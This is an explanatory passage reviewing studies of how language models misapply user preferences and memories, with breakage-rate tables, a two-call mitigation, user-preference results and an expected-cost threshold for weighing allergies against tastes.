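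Wang and colleagues then told five models to reason first about whether the profile and the retrieved memories were necessary. When the prompt contained both, this instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 16 to 91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 22 to 81. It helped much less with a subtler problem, in which models leave out options useful to the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 included 83% of the useful options when it had no information about the user, 31% when it had that information, and 39% when it was also told to reason first. In the jazz example, the instruction might stop a model from mentioning the user's dislike in an answer about museums, but not from silently leaving out a museum of music history.

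### When a preference changes the facts

Misapplied preferences can also make an answer false. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models about 7,200 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, school and university subjects, and common sense. They added preferences that should affect only the explanation, such as a wish for concise answers or historical context. They measured the breakage rate, which is the share of questions that a model gets right without the preference and wrong with it.

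| Model | Breakage rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3% |

In one case, a model correctly answered that evil spirits can't possess people. But when the user preferred context and background, it discussed beliefs from various cultures and then chose "Yes, people can be possessed by evil spirits."

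The breakage rate counts only losses, so it overstates the net harm if the preference also corrects some wrong answers. Much of the effect may come just from adding text to the prompt. With five irrelevant preferences, such as a taste for vegan skincare, Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same breakage rate (5.5%) as with a relevant one. Wang and colleagues found a loss of similar size when they put an irrelevant user profile in the prompt, which lowered accuracy on standard tests by up to 4.3%.

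Chain-of-thought and self-critique gave no consistent improvement. Okite and colleagues instead propose a two-call method. The model first answers without seeing any preferences. In the second call, it receives the answer and the preferences, and edits the answer only if a preference is relevant. With this method, the breakage rate fell to 1.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 10.8% to 3.7% for Gemma 2 9B.

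The method failed with some smaller models. Mistral 7B's breakage rate rose to 30.9%. Qwen3-8B's fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, but the share of its answers that ignored the preference rose from 7% to 26%. Editing an answer afterwards also suits style better than content. A finished explanation is easy to shorten, but a New Orleans trip planned around jazz clubs has to be planned again if the user's preference rules them out, and a recipe written without regard to an allergy may be unsafe if the edit misses an ingredient.

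### What users prefer

Most of these tests rely on researchers or models to decide when personalization is welcome. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Each compared an answer that used their memories with one that didn't. The researchers varied how readily the model should use the memories.

| Instruction | Preferred with memory | Preferred without | About the same |
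|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The more strongly the instruction encouraged personalization, the less people liked the personalized answers. There were only 821 judgments across the three instructions, so the difference between the first two could easily be chance. The researchers also selected queries where memory changed the answer substantially, which leaves out the many questions where it makes no difference. Tastes were not very stable either. When ten people repeated some comparisons three days later, they made the same choice 68% of the time.

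In comparisons where users had a clear favorite, a GPT-5.2 judge given the same memories picked the personalized answer 67% of the time, while users picked it 45% of the time. Benchmarks that use model judges to rate personalized answers may therefore reward more personalization than users want.

### An allergy and a hobby

BenchPreS and PairPref count every misapplied preference equally, but some of these errors do much more harm than others. Ignoring a peanut allergy could put the user in hospital, while mentioning the user's running hobby in an answer about laptops only adds an unnecessary sentence.

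A simple calculation shows how this should affect the decision. Let *M* be the cost of missing a preference that applies, *A* the cost of applying one that doesn't, and *p* the probability that it applies. Using the preference has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If missing an allergy is 100 times as bad as mentioning it needlessly, the model should take the allergy into account whenever the chance that it matters is above about 1%. If an unwanted joke in a letter to a court is 20 times as bad as a missing one, the model should be more than 95% sure that the joke is wanted before including it. For a harmless taste, where both errors are about equally bad, the threshold is about 50%. These numbers are only illustrations, but no single instruction about relevance can suit all three cases. The "support" and "dominate" labels in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*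 capture part of this difference.

The stricter instruction in PairPref lowered appropriate use by 4 to 9 points in most models when they picked a reply. That loss is acceptable if the preference is for hand-poured coffee, but not if it is an allergy. An application could list tastes separately from allergies and medical needs. It could tell the model to check every food suggestion against the user's allergies and medical needs, and to use tastes only when they suit the people and purpose involved. None of these studies tested such a prompt.
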